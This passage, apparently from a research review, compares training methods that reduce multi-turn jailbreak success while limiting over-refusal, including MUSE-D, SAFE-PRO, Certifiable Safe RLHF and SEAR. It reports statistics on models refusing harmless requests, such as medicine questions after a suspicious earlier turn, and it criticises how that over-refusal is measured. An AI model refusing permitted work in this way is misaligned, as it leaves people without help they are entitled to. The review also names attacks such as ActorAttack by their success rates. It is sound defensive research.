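The full method answers 93.3% of harmless prompts on average, about the same as the original model, and its attack success rate is less than a fifth of the original model's. Its refusals also come at the right time. Under attack, it allows 97% of first turns and declines 76% of seventh turns, so it hasn't learned to refuse every opening an attacker might use.

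Reinforcement learning halved the attack success rate (ASR) and raised compliance on PHTest by 7 points. Some of that gain may come from the data, because the sensitive but harmless conversations seem to have entered training only at this stage. Five of the seven attacks also supplied training conversations, though with different harmful goals. On the two attacks not used in training, the method's lead over STAIR was much smaller, with an ASR of 20.0% against STAIR's 24.2% on one and 19.2% against 20.0% on the other.

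### Rewriting risky replies

Judging each reply on the conversation so far can miss replies that look harmless but make later harm more likely. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds such replies with a tree search, which tries many continuations of an attack from each point and records the share that end in harmful help. This share is a rough, undiscounted estimate of future harm, much like a Q-value. If it exceeds a threshold, the model writes a safer version of its reply at that point. The defence, MUSE-D, then uses DPO to train the model on these pairs of original and safer replies, and on pairs from the ends of successful attacks.

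The estimate could lead to over-refusal because every simulated user is an attacker. In the opening example, harmless people asked the question 70% of the time. This kind of search would leave them out and put the chance of later harm at 80% instead of 24%. The figure would probably be even higher, because the search favours continuations that have already worked.

MUSE-D reduced ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 14% to 1%, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, MUSE-D reduced the rate from 57% to 14.5%, and DPO reduced it to 38.5%. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little, but Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, which covers open-ended conversation, fell from 7.14 to 6.71. Yan and colleagues' main results don't include a test of over-refusal, so they don't show whether the model refused more harmless questions after training.

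*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes between direct-harm turns, where the model gives the harmful help, and latent-risk turns, where an earlier reply supports the later harm. Its defence rewrites the two kinds of reply differently. A refusal is right at a direct-harm turn, but the question at a latent-risk turn could easily come from a harmless user. An answer that leaves out the risky detail would serve that user better than a refusal.

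On Qwen2.5-7B, this defence reduced the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks from 62.2% to 9.0%, compared with 29.3% for MUSE-D. (The paper gives the original average as 58.6%, which doesn't match its three separate figures.) Without the latent-risk turns, the average was 9.6%, or about three more successful attacks in 477. Most of the benefit came from the direct-harm turns, where early refusal isn't an issue.

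MUSE-D also performed differently in the two papers. After MUSE-D training, ActorAttack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 14.5% of the time in Yan and colleagues' tests and 30.8% in He and colleagues' tests. The attack that Yan's team designed succeeded 47.5% and 6.3% of the time, respectively. The two teams probably trained on different data, so the comparison may reflect one version of MUSE-D more than the method in general.

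He et al. conclude that their approach avoids over-refusal. The results they report with this claim are scores on knowledge, mathematics and science questions. A model could do well on these and still refuse harmless questions about medicines.

### Adding safety and helpfulness together

Most methods combine safety and helpfulness in a weighted sum. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, use one to train SAFE-PRO, a method for models that take images as well as text. SAFE-PRO can ask the user a question before it decides whether to help. Its reward for a conversation is

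R = 1.0 · safety + 0.2 · helpfulness − 0.3 · over-refusal + 0.05 · efficiency

Safety is 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 otherwise. Helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1, and over-refusal is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request. Efficiency falls by 0.5 with each question the model asks, which lowers the overall score by 0.025 points.

These weights determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a fraction p of users who make some request want to do harm, and the model must either answer or refuse. Leaving out efficiency, if a good answer gets full marks for helpfulness and anything else gets none, answering earns 1.2(1 − p) and refusing earns 0.7(1 − p) + p. Answering earns more as long as p is below a third. Without the over-refusal penalty, the limit drops to a sixth. With a penalty as large as the safety reward, it rises to about 55%, so answering earns more even when slightly more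 than half of the users want to do harm.

Cai and colleagues report that when the two weights were similar in early experiments, the model oscillated between over-refusal and unsafe answers. They mention this in one sentence and give no data, so it is hard to know how often this happens or why. The reason may be that both mistakes are then penalized about equally, so the mix of examples in each training batch determines which one the model learns to avoid.

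With the final weights, SAFE-PRO refused 19.7% of the requests in MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests with images that make them look unsafe. It refused 33.5% when the team trained it without the over-refusal penalty. The penalty didn't make the model less safe, since the attack success rate in the team's own dialogues was 15.8% with it and 18.0% without it.

In a version that couldn't ask questions, attack success rose to 38.5% and over-refusal to 35.2%. The reward formula helps explain why. If a question reveals the user's purpose, the model can help harmless users and refuse the others, so asking is better than answering at once whenever p is above 2.5%. But this depends on honest replies. In the training data, users who want to do harm admit it when asked, but a real attacker would claim to be harmless. The test dialogues also use simulated users, so they may overstate how much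 asking helps.

Choosing weights also takes trial and error. A larger weight on helpfulness doesn't always produce a more helpful model, as TAD-Align's results showed.

### Setting a limit on harm

A weighted sum keeps rewarding extra safety, so a model that is already rarely harmful can still gain by refusing more. The alternative is to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit d. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, does this with a multiplier λ that rises during training while harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace this with a fixed penalty and maximise

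E[helpfulness] − λ · max(E[harm] − d, 0)

Below the limit the penalty is zero, and only helpfulness counts. (Training also includes the usual KL penalty.)

They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible helpfulness reward. If helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1 and the developer tolerates an excess of 0.05, λ must be at least 20. The proof assumes the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ must be twice as large. The guarantee covers only average harm as the scoring model measures it, so it doesn't rule out harm in any particular conversation.

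In practice, λ still trades off safety against helpfulness. When Pandit and colleagues set it to 30, all the test replies scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many replies to attacks remained unsafe. They used 20 in their main training runs.

Changing the model that scores harm helped about as much as changing the penalty. Human reviewers judged whether replies to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of attack prompts, were both safe and helpful. With Safe RLHF's original penalty and scoring model, 47.0% of replies were both. Changing only the penalty raised the figure to 62.5%, changing only the scoring model raised it to 64.5%, and changing both raised it to 85.5%.

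Safe RLHF's scoring model often reacted to alarming words. In a test with 466 safe replies, it marked 422 as unsafe, while the new model marked 22. Training with a scoring model that raises so many false alarms will cause over-refusal under any reward formula, and longer conversations create more opportunities for scoring errors.

Pandit and colleagues mainly test single prompts and leave better handling of multi-turn prompts to future work. A limit on harm over a whole conversation would cap the total but would not determine which reply should change. A model could stay within the limit by refusing innocent openings, so the developer would also have to assign credit to individual turns.

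### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, June 2026) proposes a different way to combine conflicting aims. Kim and Kumar argue that a safety-trained model's reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. A model that never considers what a harmful version of a request would involve may refuse anything that sounds similar to the harmful version.

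On harmful prompts, the method rewards the model separately for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. The exploration reward is capped at 0.3, while the answer reward can reach 1. On harmless prompts, the method rewards helpfulness.

At first, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole output. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Calculating separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer kept the reasoning from growing ever more harmful. GRPO's single score for a whole conversation causes a similar problem.

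The resulting model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. A model trained with the shared total scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for safe answers to harmful prompts scored 0.892.

The combined score is the quadratic mean of the share of attacks defended and the share of harmless prompts answered. This average favors unbalanced models. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71, and one with rates of 100% and 80% would score slightly higher than one with 90% on both. A lead of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence of a better balance.

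SEAR's tests also use single prompts. Exploring a harmful reading of a prompt could be more useful in a conversation, where the history gives the model more context, but that is untested. The reasoning can contain harmful material, so a developer would have to hide it from users.

### What over-refusal tests miss

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 machine-written prompts that are meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Both are useful for finding models that refuse prompts because of their wording rather than their meaning.

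Neither is a good test of the early refusals in the opening example. Attackers try to start with questions that don't sound dangerous. A model trained on their conversations could learn to refuse ordinary questions about chemistry or medicine while still answering everything in XSTest.

Single-prompt tests also can't show how a model reacts when earlier messages look suspicious. A nurse may ask about a dangerous dose, get a refusal, explain the reason and then ask how to store the medicine. The model would answer that last question in a single-prompt test because it is harmless on its own, but might refuse it in the conversation because of the earlier exchange. Miah and colleagues say that over-refusal is particularly acute in multi-turn dialogue, yet both of their tests for it use single prompts. The multi-turn methods that report XSTest have the same limitation, including MTSA, whose own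 figures conflict.

Small refusal rates also add up over a conversation. If a model wrongly refuses 3% of harmless messages, and the refusals are independent, 26% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one.

A few tests do use harmless conversations. TurnGate's dataset includes thousands, and the tests of Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling measure how often simulated benign users achieve their goals. This is better than counting refusals because it also detects evasive answers. Cai and colleagues run each of their 391 test dialogues with both a harmless and a harmful user. Since both users start with the same ambiguous request, a model can't do well by treating them alike.

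None of these three tests follows a refused harmful request with a harmless one from the same user, so they don't measure whether a model goes back to helping after a refusal. Miah and colleagues turned 600 OR-Bench prompts into conversations in which up to three exchanges build gradually towards the sensitive but harmless question. They used these conversations for training, but a held-out set would be a good test of whether escalation alone triggers a refusal.

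### A fair comparison

To test whether crediting early turns for later harm causes over-refusal, a developer could train several copies of one model that differ only in how much later rewards count. The copies would need the same training conversations, simulated users, scoring models, KL penalty and amount of training. They would also need the same output format, since ShallowDefend's decision line raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts even without training.

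The test conversations should come in pairs whose user messages are identical up to some turn, after which one conversation leads to a harmful request and the other to a harmless one. Any refusal in the shared part would then count as an over-refusal in the harmless version. Recording the turn at which the model refuses would show whether it refuses earlier as γ rises.

Attack success rates can be compared fairly only between models with similar rates of over-refusal. A monitor such as TurnGate has a threshold that developers can adjust to match over-refusal rates. A chat model usually has no such setting, so developers would have to train each version with several different weights on helpfulness and compare the resulting curves of attack success against over-refusal.

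The tests would also have to be large enough to detect small differences in refusal rates. With XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, a difference between 5% and 8% is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 harmless conversations, it would be about 2.7 standard errors. The developer would still need to repeat the training several times, since two runs with the same settings can differ by a few points.
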